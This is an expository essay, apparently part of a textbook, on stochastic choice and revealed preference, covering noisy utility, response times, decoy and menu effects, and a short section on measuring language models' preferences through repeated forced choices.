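All three people rank the prizes in the same way, so an analyst couldn't distinguish them by single choices. Frequencies help a little, because the most risk-averse person's gaps are in a different order from the other two's. But the risk-seeking person and the moderately risk-averse one have the same order, so an analyst who knew only that larger gaps produce higher frequencies couldn't tell whether a person with that order likes or dislikes risk. An analyst who assumed Thurstone's curve could get a very precise answer from enough data, but that precision would depend on the curve, which people usually choose for convenience.

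### Options that are hard to compare

A child choosing between a bicycle and a pony hesitates, and would pick each about half the time. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and the child immediately picks it over the first. By strong transitivity, the child should be at least as sure about choosing the bicycle with the bell over the pony as over the plain bicycle, but the child still hesitates. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells this story, which Luce and Suppes credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, and shows that real choices often follow the same pattern.

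They give examples from three experiments. Prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. Students at Caltech chose between lotteries, and female túngara frogs chose between the recorded calls of males. Here are the percentages for three options in each experiment:

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85 | 50 | 67 |
| Lotteries | 95 | 50 | 78 |
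| Frog calls | 63 | 84 | 69 |

Strong transitivity requires the last number in each row to be at least as high as both of the others, and it never is. The reason is clearest with the rectangles, because comparing their areas has a right answer. Rectangle a was slightly larger than b and c, which were equal in area. People noticed the difference 85 per cent of the time when the shapes were similar but only 67 per cent of the time when they weren't.

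He and Natenzon therefore study a formula that divides the utility difference by a distance d, which is larger the more the two options differ in kind:

P(a, {a, b}) = F([u(a) − u(b)] / d(a, b)).

The distance has to behave like distance on a map, so going directly from a to c can't be further than going through b. They prove that choices between pairs fit this formula if and only if the choices satisfy moderate transitivity. Moderate transitivity means that if a is chosen over b and b over c, each at least half the time, then the probability of choosing a over c must be greater than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. Every row of the table satisfies this condition.

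Moderate transitivity is a weaker condition than strong transitivity. An even weaker condition requires only that if a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. With five options, fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the choice probabilities that this weakest condition allows are also moderately transitive.

If He and Natenzon are right, an observer can't infer the utility gap from the frequency alone. The 85% and the 67% come from the same difference in area, but with the logit curve, the dissimilar rectangles would have to be about 2.4 times as far apart as the similar ones. He and Natenzon call the whole fraction the strength of preference, but it doesn't measure how much more someone wants one option than another, since someone might want the pony far more than the bicycle and still waver between them.

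The students who chose between lotteries in Los Angeles also fit this picture. One easy question offered 17 tokens for certain or a lottery that paid 17 or 18. The lottery was worth only half a token more on average, but it could never pay less than the certain option. Just 6 per cent of the students changed their answers. In a hard question, one lottery paid 38 or 77 and the other paid 16 or 94. Their average payoffs differed by more than seven tokens, yet 39 per cent of the students changed their answers even when the repeats were far apart. Closeness in average payoff or estimated utility did little to explain which answers students changed.

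### How the less valuable option can win

So far, the noise has treated both options alike. Without that assumption, a choice frequency doesn't even show which option is better on average.

Let a be tea and b coffee, and suppose that tea's average utility is 1 below coffee's. Each morning, noise changes the difference between them. With probability 0.6 it moves the difference 2 towards tea, and with probability 0.4 it moves it 3 towards coffee. The noise favours neither drink on average, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The person picks whichever drink is better that morning:

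| Probability | Noise | Tea's utility minus coffee's | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +2 | −1 + 2 = +1 | Tea |
| 0.4 | −3 | −1 − 3 = −4 | Coffee |

A person might choose tea on 60 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, but want tea only slightly more on the tea mornings and coffee much more on the others. If the household could stock only one of the drinks, coffee would then serve this person better, even though they choose tea more often.

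Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that without assumptions about the noise, choosing one option most of the time never proves that its average utility is higher. Ann, who picked x over y 99 times out of 100, could still have a higher average utility for y. If x were better by 1 on those 99 occasions, y would have to be better by more than 99 on the remaining one. That is hard to believe about tea and coffee, but easier to believe about life jackets, because leaving one at home is slightly more convenient on most trips but could be fatal on one. A frequency near 100 per cent is therefore better evidence than one near 60, but only because it takes a more extreme asymmetry for the other option to have the higher average utility.

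Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that asymmetric noise arises naturally in models where a person's attitude to risk varies. Even if the shifts in attitude are symmetric, a small shift in one direction can change a gamble's value by more than an equal shift in the other.

One could object that average utility has no clear meaning here. If only the ranking on each morning is real, as the ordinalists thought, there are no gaps in utility to average, so the observer can't be wrong about the average. The objection is stronger when the 60 and the 40 are different people, because the average then compares one person's gain with another's. But anyone who accepts the objection must also give up the idea that the 60 measures how much the person wants tea.

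Another response is to define the preferred option as the one picked more than half the time. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) uses this definition in a dispute about expected utility. Suppose one question offers a choice between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £45. A second question divides both probabilities by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of £30 or a 20 per cent chance of £45. Under expected utility, a person who prefers the £30 option in one question must prefer it in the other. Many experimenters have found that people switch towards the £45 option in the second question, a pattern known as the common ratio effect.

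Noise can produce a similar pattern in someone who maximises expected utility. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. If the gap is 1.2 in the first question, the logit rule predicts that the person will choose the £30 in 77 per cent of trials. In the second question the gap is 0.3, and the predicted figure is 57 per cent. An experimenter who compared the two frequencies would wrongly conclude that the person had violated expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid instead ask whether the option chosen more often has changed. In this example it hasn't, since both figures are above half. By their test, 41 per cent of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the effect in 78 per cent of the same studies.

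Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that their test doesn't mislead in several common models of noisy choice. But if the test is used to define preference, it ignores the size of the majority, and it would count the person in the table above as preferring tea.

### What response times add

People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern to recover some of the information about preferences that choice frequencies leave out. In the example above, the person should choose coffee quickly, because it is better by 4 on the mornings they choose it, and tea slowly, because it is better by only 1. So if the person chooses coffee faster than tea, they may not prefer tea overall, even though they choose it more often.

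Suppose an observer times the choices of two people, Cara and Dev, who each take 60 teas and 40 coffees:

| Choices made within | Cara: tea | Cara: coffee | Dev: tea | Dev: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The condition is that tea must be level or ahead at every possible time limit. In symbols, if p is the probability of picking tea, and F_tea(t) and F_coffee(t) are the fractions of teas and coffees picked within time t, then

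(1 − p) × F_coffee(t) ≤ p × F_tea(t) for every t.

If Dev's choices also meet this condition at the times between those in the table, tea's average utility for him is at least as high as coffee's, whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose a choice within one second means that the chosen drink was better by at least some amount m. Then tea was better by at least m on 20 mornings, and coffee on only 10. If tea is better by m or more at least as often as coffee is, whatever the value of m, then coffee can't have the higher average utility. The observer doesn't need to know what m is. Cara's choices don't meet the condition, so the observer can't tell which drink has the higher average utility for her.

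This argument assumes that an advantage of a given size produces the same choice speed for either drink, but not that the noise is symmetric. If the noise is symmetric, as in the logit rule and Thurstone's theory, the condition always holds for whichever option the person picks more often, so an analyst who believes in one of those models can use the condition without giving up any conclusions about which option is preferred.

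*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports an experiment with 31 people and 17 snacks. Response times and choice frequencies together revealed the preference for slightly more than 60 per cent of the choices that varied, and left it open for the rest.

Response times can help to predict choices between options that have never been offered together. Suppose someone chooses tea over water on 86 mornings out of 100 and coffee over water on 75. If the noise in these choices is symmetric, both drinks are better than water on average. But the noise may be larger for one pair than for the other, so the higher frequency doesn't prove that the person prefers tea to coffee. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the times to compare are those at each drink's median advantage over water. The 50 fastest choices of tea come from the mornings when tea's advantage was largest, so the 50th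 fastest corresponds to the median advantage, which is also the average when noise is symmetric. If the 50th fastest choice of tea took 1.2 seconds and the 50th fastest choice of coffee took 0.9, then coffee has the larger average advantage. This predicts that the person will usually choose coffee over tea, even though they chose tea over water more often than coffee over water.

In the snack experiment, predictions of this kind used only choices between each snack and a single reference snack. About 80 per cent of the predictions were right, compared with about 74 per cent for a logit model. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, found a larger advantage for lotteries. In two data sets, the method predicted 76 and 72 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with at most 60 and 59 per cent for the standard models. The advantage disappeared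 when they used response times to predict exact choice frequencies, which required assuming that noise has the same distribution for every pair.

Jordan's more recent paper, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), extends these methods. It estimates strength of preference by choosing the number x that minimises tx²/2 − zx, where t is the response time and z records the choice (for example, +1 for tea and −1 for coffee). For a single choice, x = z/t, so a quick choice counts as a strong preference. For 60 teas and 40 coffees, z adds up to +20, so the estimate is 0.2 if the 100 choices took 100 seconds in total and 0.1 if they took 200. Two people with the same choice frequencies can therefore have different estimated strengths. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, Jordan found that response times improved predictions and affected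 the estimates of economically important quantities. Because this simple version uses only the total time rather than the time of each choice, it would favour tea for both Cara and Dev.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Benkert and colleagues looked separately at the pairs in the snack experiment for which predictions depended on response times alone. Only about 65 per cent of those predictions were right. Accuracy rose towards 100 per cent as the gap between the two times widened, which suggests that the link between speed and utility differs somewhat from one pair of snacks to another. People may choose quickly between snacks that are easy to compare, even when the snacks are close in value.

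Benkert and colleagues also used response times to estimate what people would choose without a default. About 600 people said whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine. When the preselected answer was to have no appointment, 34.2 per cent declined the vaccine, and when it was to keep an existing appointment, 30.3 per cent did. The researchers used the choices and response times under these two defaults to predict that 33.8 per cent would decline if neither answer was preselected. In a group asked this way, 33.5 per cent did. Averaging the rates under the two defaults would have given 32.3 per cent. The prediction was this close partly by luck. When the researchers redrew the samples at random 5,000 times, the response-time method came closest in 55 per cent of them, and the simple average in 23 per cent.

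All these methods require that speed reflects how much better the chosen option is at that moment. If the tea is at the front of the cupboard and the coffee is at the back, the person will be quicker to take tea for reasons unrelated to its value. An observer can correct for people who are slow at everything by timing them on an unrelated question, but this doesn't correct for where the tea and coffee are kept. Deliberate randomising causes a similar problem. Someone who has decided in advance to have coffee on Tuesdays and Fridays will take it without hesitation on those days, however little they prefer it to tea.

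## How the choice environment changes what is chosen

Someone may pick the tea more often, as well as faster, if it is kept at the front of the cupboard. Its position is part of the choice environment, which is the menu and everything else about the setting that can affect the choice. Choice frequencies would be much easier to interpret if only the menu mattered and new options affected old ones only by taking choices away from them. Researchers have tested this idea mainly through a condition called regularity, which is much weaker than Luce's constant-ratio rule.

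### Regularity

Regularity means that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be picked. In symbols, if x is on menu A, and menu B contains everything on A and perhaps more, then

P(x, B) ≤ P(x, A).

When all three drinks are available, the person at breakfast takes tea on 60 per cent of mornings. If the water runs out, tea's share must be at least 60 per cent.

Every random-utility model implies regularity, as Block and Marschak proved in 1960. Im (2024), in *“Stochastic Choice Theory” by Tomasz Strzalecki*, sets out the model so that the proof takes one step. The agent picks x from the larger menu B only when x ranks above everything else on it. Any such ranking also puts x above everything else on the smaller menu A, so the agent would pick x there too. The probability of picking x from B therefore can't be higher than the probability of picking it from A.

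If every choice probability is 0 or 1, regularity is the same condition as Sen's alpha. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, call it arguably the weakest rationality condition for choices that vary. They also prove that if regularity holds on every possible menu, it limits how far choices can differ between overlapping menus, even when neither menu contains the other. Suppose a person at home chooses coffee 30 per cent of the time and tea 60 per cent. A hotel serves coffee, water and juice, and tea is the only drink from home that it lacks. Coffee can gain at most tea's 60 points, so the person can choose coffee at the hotel at most 90 per cent of the time.

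A clear violation of regularity would therefore rule out Luce's rule, Thurstone's theory and the nested logit model all at once, whatever weights the analyst gave the options. Many other effects of the menu are less damaging. When a blue bus takes its passengers mostly from the red bus, it breaks the constant-ratio rule but not regularity. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, show that the same is true of the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular relative to a rival when a new option makes it the middle one. (Im lists this effect among the violations of regularity, because in some experiments the middle option's share of all choices has also gone up.)

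### The decoy effect

In 1977 Luce could still write that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Five years later, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported that people often break it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and television sets, each described by two numbers. This was one of the choices of beer:

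| | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper than the competitor but not as good. The decoy costs the same as the target and is worse, so nobody has a reason to pick it. But the decoy is still cheaper than the competitor, so the competitor isn't better on both price and quality.

Only 2 per cent of choices went to decoys, but adding a decoy changed the other choices. One of the cars got 44 per cent of the choices without a decoy and 66 per cent with one. Across the six products and the different positions for the decoy, the target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, and the average gain was about nine percentage points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was only three points lower, at 53 per cent instead of 56. Huber and colleagues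 suspected that many of these students had repeated their earlier answers.

They also suggested why earlier tests had missed the effect. A normal new product takes customers from the existing ones, which can hide any boost it gives to one of them, but the boost from a decoy is easier to see because almost nobody chooses the decoy itself.

One explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of quality. The beers run from 50 to 70 without it and from 40 to 70 with it, which might make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But then a decoy with a quality of 30 should have worked even better, and in the experiment such extreme decoys did no better than moderate ones. Another explanation is that the target is easy to compare with the decoy and comes out better, which gives an undecided person a reason to pick it.

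### The dispute over replication

Dozens of experiments reproduced the decoy effect, but nearly all described the products with numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could see or taste at least one of the relevant qualities, or read about it in words. Each study had between 68 and 681 participants, and none found a decoy effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a watery version of the grape drink cut the share of people who chose the regular grape drink from 53 per cent to 39.

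Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they described them. These are the percentages of people who picked the target in three of their experiments:

| Options | Description | No decoy | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for hundreds of dollars | Chance as a number | 14 | 28 |
| | Chance as part of a wheel | 24 | 26 |
| Gambles for small sums | Chance as a number | 21 | 37 |
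| | Chance as part of a wheel | 34 | 35 |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a number | 33 | 57 |
| | Picture quality as a photo | 53 | 35 |

A repeat of the television study with about 4,000 people again found a decoy effect with numbers and none with photos. Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which succeeded reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that nobody should expect the effect when people can't easily see that the target beats the decoy, or when they already know which option they want.

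Later work suggests that numbers matter because they show amounts, and that pictures of amounts can have the same effect. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed about 1,500 people a photograph of two full bottles of olive oil, one big and one small, and asked them to imagine buying one. Bigger bottles cost more. Some people also saw a decoy, a third bottle that was the same size as one of the others but had less oil in it.

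| Decoy | Chose the small full bottle (%) | Chose the big full bottle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.1 | 19.9 |
| None | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Big | 30.1 | 69.9 |

These percentages leave out the 24 people who picked a decoy. Even if all 24 had seen the big decoy, the big full bottle would still have received about 67 per cent of the choices in that group, so the result violates regularity. The effect survived when Brendl and colleagues added price tags and when they placed the decoy away from its target. But when the options differed in qualities that don't come in amounts, such as colour or shape, decoys made their targets less popular. Someone who sees two blue shirts and a white one may think of the blue shirts as a pair, and the worse one may then make the better one less appealing, much as the watery grape drink may have put people off grape.

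The decoy effect is real but less general than its fame suggests, and many studies of it don't test regularity, the rule that adding an option can't raise an existing option's share of all choices. Suppose a target and a competitor each have 50 per cent of the choices, and a new option changes the shares to 48 for the target, 40 for the competitor and 12 for itself. The target's share of the choices between the first two has risen from 50 to about 55 per cent, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. But its share of all choices has fallen, which is consistent with regularity. *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac's meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably changed relative shares but only weakly raised the target's share of all choices. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found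 that regularity failed only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

Tests without decoys produce less evidence against random utility. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which 141 people chose from every menu of two or more options in a set. The experiment gave strong evidence against random utility for four of them.

The decoy effect seems to be small in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain, using prices and average ratings from Vivino, a website and app where people rate wines. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other rated higher. When the other wines in the shop were on average both more expensive and lower rated than one of the pair, that wine was chosen roughly one percentage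 point more often. The researchers inferred which wines were available from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day, so they can't have known exactly what each shopper saw.

### Too many jams

Regularity also applies to the option of buying nothing, so adding jams to a shop's range should not make customers more likely to leave without one. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described a tasting booth in a Californian food shop that displayed either 6 jams or 24. About 40 per cent of passers-by stopped at the small display and 60 per cent at the large one. Of those who stopped, 30 per cent bought a jam after seeing the small display, but only 3 per cent after seeing the large one.

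Im counts this as a violation of regularity, since the share who bought nothing rose from 70 per cent to 97. The large display may have attracted people who were merely curious, but that can't be the whole explanation, because buyers also fell from about 12 per cent to 2 as a share of everyone who walked past. A better objection is that the menu didn't change. Everyone who wanted a jam had to fetch it from the same shelf, which held the brand's full range, and the difference was in the display they had seen on the way.

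The result has not proved general. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. Individual results varied widely, and more options sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results and concluded that large menus discourage people from choosing under particular conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Someone who leaves without jam for those reasons has postponed the comparison and may like several of the 24 jams better than nothing, so an observer would be wrong to record "prefers no jam".

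### Options that go unnoticed

A shopper facing 24 jams may look at only five of them. Economists call the options that a person evaluates the consideration set. The person doesn't choose options outside this set, but hasn't rejected them either.

The choice environment can make choice frequencies badly misleading. Suppose the person at breakfast always prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. The coffee is at the back of the cupboard, and they notice it on only 30 per cent of mornings. Independently, they notice the tea on six mornings out of seven, and they can always see the tap. Each morning they drink their favourite of the options they notice. They have coffee on 30 per cent of mornings, tea on 0.7 × 6/7 = 60 per cent, and water on the remaining 10 per cent. These are the figures in the original record, even though this person likes coffee best.

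Other menus would expose the difference. This table compares the predictions from Luce weights with those from unnoticed options, in percentages:

| Menu | Explanation | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Either | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Tea and water | Either | 86 | – | 14 |
| Coffee and water | Luce weights | – | 75 | 25 |
| Coffee and water | Unnoticed options | – | 30 | 70 |

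If the tea runs out, coffee isn't chosen any more often, because the person was already taking coffee whenever they noticed it. If the coffee runs out, tea is chosen more often, because the person had been taking coffee when they noticed both. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied this model and showed that an analyst can recover the ranking by checking which options are chosen more often when others disappear. The method requires that the chance of noticing one option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.

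With that assumption, the model satisfies regularity, so passing the test doesn't show that people considered everything. Without it, regularity can fail, as in *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), where noticing one option can bring a related one to mind and so produce the decoy effect. For example, a shopper might prefer the target to the competitor but notice the target only half the time. The shopper also notices a decoy half the time, independently, and noticing it makes them notice the target too. Adding the decoy raises the chance that they consider the target, and therefore choose it, from 1/2 to 3/4, without changing how they rank the products.

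Shortlists can have a similar effect. Someone might consider both tea and coffee on a short menu, but only the teas on a long one. Tea's share then rises as the menu grows. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies people who make a shortlist and then choose from it by the logit rule. It proves that regularity holds for every possible set of weights only if they shortlist as a utility maximiser would.

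### What the other options were

An option's value to someone may also depend on the range of things they compare it with. In a 1954 hearing experiment, people judged which tones were half as loud as a 90-decibel reference tone. They chose the middle of whichever range they had heard, which was about 60 decibels for tones between 55 and 65, about 70 for tones between 65 and 75, and about 80 for tones between 75 and 85.

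*Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar result with gambles. The researchers first asked 14 students to put their own values on 20 gambles, such as a 60 per cent chance of £400. Another 16 students then picked each gamble's value from four suggested answers. Half saw only answers below the first group's average, and the other half only answers above it.

If people already had a value in mind, they would pick the answer closest to it. Those whose value was above the average would pick the highest of the low answers, and those whose value was below the average would pick the lowest of the high answers. At least one of these two answers would therefore get at least half of the choices in its group. Both got significantly less than half, and the choices were spread over the four answers similarly in both groups.

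In a second experiment, 35 new volunteers put their own values on the gambles. Another 27 then chose from answers that were below the average of those values for some gambles and above it for others, shown in random order. This time they picked answers closer to the average more often, but the effect was still there. The samples were small, and students may have taken the suggested answers as a hint about what a gamble was worth. Even so, it is hard to believe that they had a definite price for each gamble before they saw the answers. Stewart and colleagues report that the other gambles on offer also strongly affected which gamble people preferred.

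The range can affect choices long after the other options have gone. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, had 800 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols paid better. In some pairs the prize was ten points and in others it was one point. The better symbol in each pair won 75 per cent of the time, and the worse one 25 per cent. The researchers then rearranged the pairs:

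| Symbol | Average points | Position in its original pair |
|---|---|---|
| Worse symbol, ten-point prize | 2.5 | Loser |
| Better symbol, one-point prize | 0.75 | Winner |

When these two appeared together, people often preferred the one that paid 0.75, because it had been the better symbol in its original pair. The researchers suggest that people rescale each prize to the range of its pair, so that winning one point in a one-point pair feels like winning ten in a ten-point pair. The learned values are then 0.25 and 0.75, which puts the lower-paying symbol ahead. This rescaling makes it easier to tell the symbols in a pair apart, and the mistake was more common when the original task had been easier. *Intrinsic Rewards Explain Context-Sensitive Valuation in Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes instead that people reward themselves internally for picking the better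 symbol of a pair.

On either account, two people can face the same menu, laid out the same way, and choose differently because they had previously seen the options alongside different alternatives. Here, the points were worth the same in every pair, so they also provide an independent measure of value. By that measure, the option people chose more often was worth less than a third as much as the other.

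### Menus that someone else assigns

All the comparisons so far assume that the people facing different menus are similar. Experimenters ensure this by assigning menus at random, but shops, insurance brokers and delivery apps often show people what they are likely to want. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how far such targeting can distort the results.

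In his example, a delivery app lists Aki, a sushi restaurant, and Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. Half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. A third restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders. The app adds Chiyo to the list for 90 per cent of the sushi lovers and 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. Out of 100 users, the orders are:

| List | Order from Aki | Order from Bella Napoli | Aki's share |
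|---|---|---|---|
| Without Chiyo | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| With Chiyo | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Every user orders from the same restaurant whichever list they see. Aki's share is nine times as high on the list with an overpriced rival because the app shows the two lists to groups of users with different preferences. The same difference in share would look like an enormous decoy effect to someone who didn't know how the app had sorted the users.

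Wang proves that any set of choice frequencies can arise in this way. For every recorded choice, Wang supposes that the person likes the chosen option best of all and that somebody showed them that particular menu, which makes every choice rational. So unless an analyst knows something about how people came to see their menus, no record of choices can count as evidence against regularity, or even against random utility as a whole.

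The data can still be useful if they include how often each list appeared. Both lists contain Aki and Bella Napoli, and 50 of the 100 users chose Aki over Bella Napoli, so Aki would get exactly 50 per cent if everyone saw the short list. If everyone saw the long list, the 45 who chose Aki from it would still choose Aki, but the 5 who chose Aki from the short list might prefer Chiyo. Aki's share would therefore be between 45 and 50 per cent, which means that adding Chiyo can't have helped Aki. Wang also shows that an analyst can find the exact shares by comparing several cities with different tastes, if the app uses the same rule in every city to decide which list each user sees, and bases that decision only on what it expects the user to order.

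This problem doesn't affect the olive oil experiment, because people were randomly assigned to see a decoy or not. It is a bigger worry for the wine study, since a supermarket may stock different bottles in areas where people prefer better wine, and even a slight tendency to do so could produce a difference of one percentage point.

### When a reversal is reasonable

Some people break regularity for good reasons. Sen gave several examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her chance of taking a particular apple therefore rises from zero when another apple is added to the menu, which violates both alpha and regularity. She is behaving consistently, because she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one.

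In another of Sen's examples, a guest accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The menu gives the guest information about the host, much as frog legs on a menu suggest a good kitchen. The apple example is different because the second apple changes what it means to take the first without telling the guest anything new.

Huber and colleagues recount two similar cases from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and doesn't want one that a neighbour could also buy. If the shop gets a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu becomes more likely to order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

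A liking for mixtures can have the same effect, even when the menu has no social meaning and carries no information. *Deliberately Stochastic* shows that people who randomise on purpose, like many of the students who changed their answers when a question came up three times in a row, must sometimes violate regularity. Take again the person who is unsure how to value money and goes by the lower of two valuations, but add a certain payment to the two lotteries:

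| Option | First valuation | Second valuation | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payment | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Lottery A | $10 | $4 | $4 |
| Lottery B | $4 | $10 | $4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | $7 | $7 | $7 |

When the only options are the certain payment and lottery A, this person takes the payment. When lottery B is added, they toss a coin to choose between the lotteries, so their probability of choosing A rises from 0 to 1/2. They value the coin toss more than either lottery alone because each lottery makes up for the other's weakness.

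Sen concluded that we can't judge whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. For example, a change in frequencies that looks like confusion when someone chooses between beers is good manners when they choose an apple.

### Putting the setting into the option

One reply is that Sen's guest faces different options in the two cases. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so an observer who records both as "apple" has described the options badly. When they are described better, the two menus share only the option of taking nothing, and her choices no longer break any rule.

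This seems right about the apples, since the guest herself would describe the options that way. But the same reply works for everything. An observer could call the cheap beer "cheap beer next to a worse one" whenever the decoy is there, and the decoy effect would disappear. If every description includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus. Alpha, regularity and the constant-ratio rule all compare the same option across menus, so they could never fail, but they also couldn't help predict a choice from a new menu, however many past choices the observer had seen.

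In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, but mountaineering over home because it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone climbing. His choices are circular unless "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are different options. Under Broome's rule, cowardice might make them different, whereas being offered alongside a worse beer presumably doesn't make a beer a different option.

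The rule restores the theory's content, but someone has to decide which differences it is rational to care about, and they can't work that out from the choices themselves. Inferring values from behaviour therefore requires some prior view about values.

A more modest limit is to require that a new description also predict choices the observer hasn't yet seen. If the guest objects to taking the last of something, she should also leave the last biscuit and the last chair, and take a biscuit when there are two. If the description fits only her choices among apples, it doesn't explain them. Passing this test shows that she cares about such things, but not that she is right to. A description based on a decoy can also pass, since "next to a worse one" does predict some new choices between products described by numbers. An observer can then forecast what people will buy, but still has to decide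 whether a beer is any better for the drinker because a worse one was next to it.

### Forced choices put to language models

Researchers now use repeated choices to study language models, whose choice environment is mostly the wording of the question. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two possible events they preferred, with no option to decline. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the answers, and fitted utilities to the choice frequencies using a version of Thurstone's theory. The fit was better for more capable models, which the researchers took as evidence that those models had coherent values.

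Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined tests of the cultural values that models express in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that answers often shifted with the order of the options and the format of the question, sometimes enough to change a test's conclusion. Averaging the results from both orders of a pair removes a general bias towards the option listed first, but it also hides how strong that bias is. A model that always picks the first option will choose each one 50 per cent of the time, as will a model that compares the two and finds them equally good. Treating "listed first" as part of the option would make the first model's choices consistent, but few people would call a preference for the first position a value.

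Adding options can also change the answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on questions with correct answers, such as which category a bank customer's message belongs to. Adding an unrelated category changed the model's top choice for 5 to 6 per cent of messages, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it for 15 per cent. The near-copy changed the top choice for 31 per cent of messages where the original choice was close. The model showed no decoy effect of the kind Huber and colleagues found. Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, as a blue bus takes passengers from a red one, and raised the odds of the right answer by about 10 per cent.

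## Building one ranking from many menus

Layout, wording and options that nobody takes can all change what people choose, so choices from different menus often conflict. An observer who has to act on these choices needs a way to combine them into one ranking. *Choice and individual welfare* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2008) illustrates the problem with the example of choosing a present for a friend. The friend picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, and you have to decide which of the three to give them.

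Let x be a scarf, y a book and z a candle. The friend chose the scarf when the only other option was the book, which is a reason to give the scarf. But the friend chose the book when all three were available, so the book was chosen over two alternatives and the scarf over only one, which is a reason to give the book. The two choices violate alpha, so no single ranking explains both, and standard revealed-preference theory doesn't determine which gift to give.

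### From shares to scores

Chambers and Hayashi studied rules that turn any record of choices, however inconsistent, into a complete ranking. Each rule starts from each option's share of the choices on each menu. They don't assume that the ranking is the true preference of the person choosing, or even that the person has one.

Their main condition is called combination. Suppose the friend faces the same menus every day but chooses differently on weekdays and at weekends. If the scarf ranks at least as high as the book in both the weekday and weekend data, it must do so in the pooled data. If it also ranks strictly higher in either set, it must rank strictly higher in the pooled data.

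This sounds harmless, but it rules out some natural methods, such as ranking options by the number of menus on which they are the most popular choice. Add a mug to the possible presents, and suppose the friend's choices split between the scarf and the book like this, in percentages:

| Menu | Weekdays | Weekends | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf, book | 60–40 | 10–90 | 35–65 |
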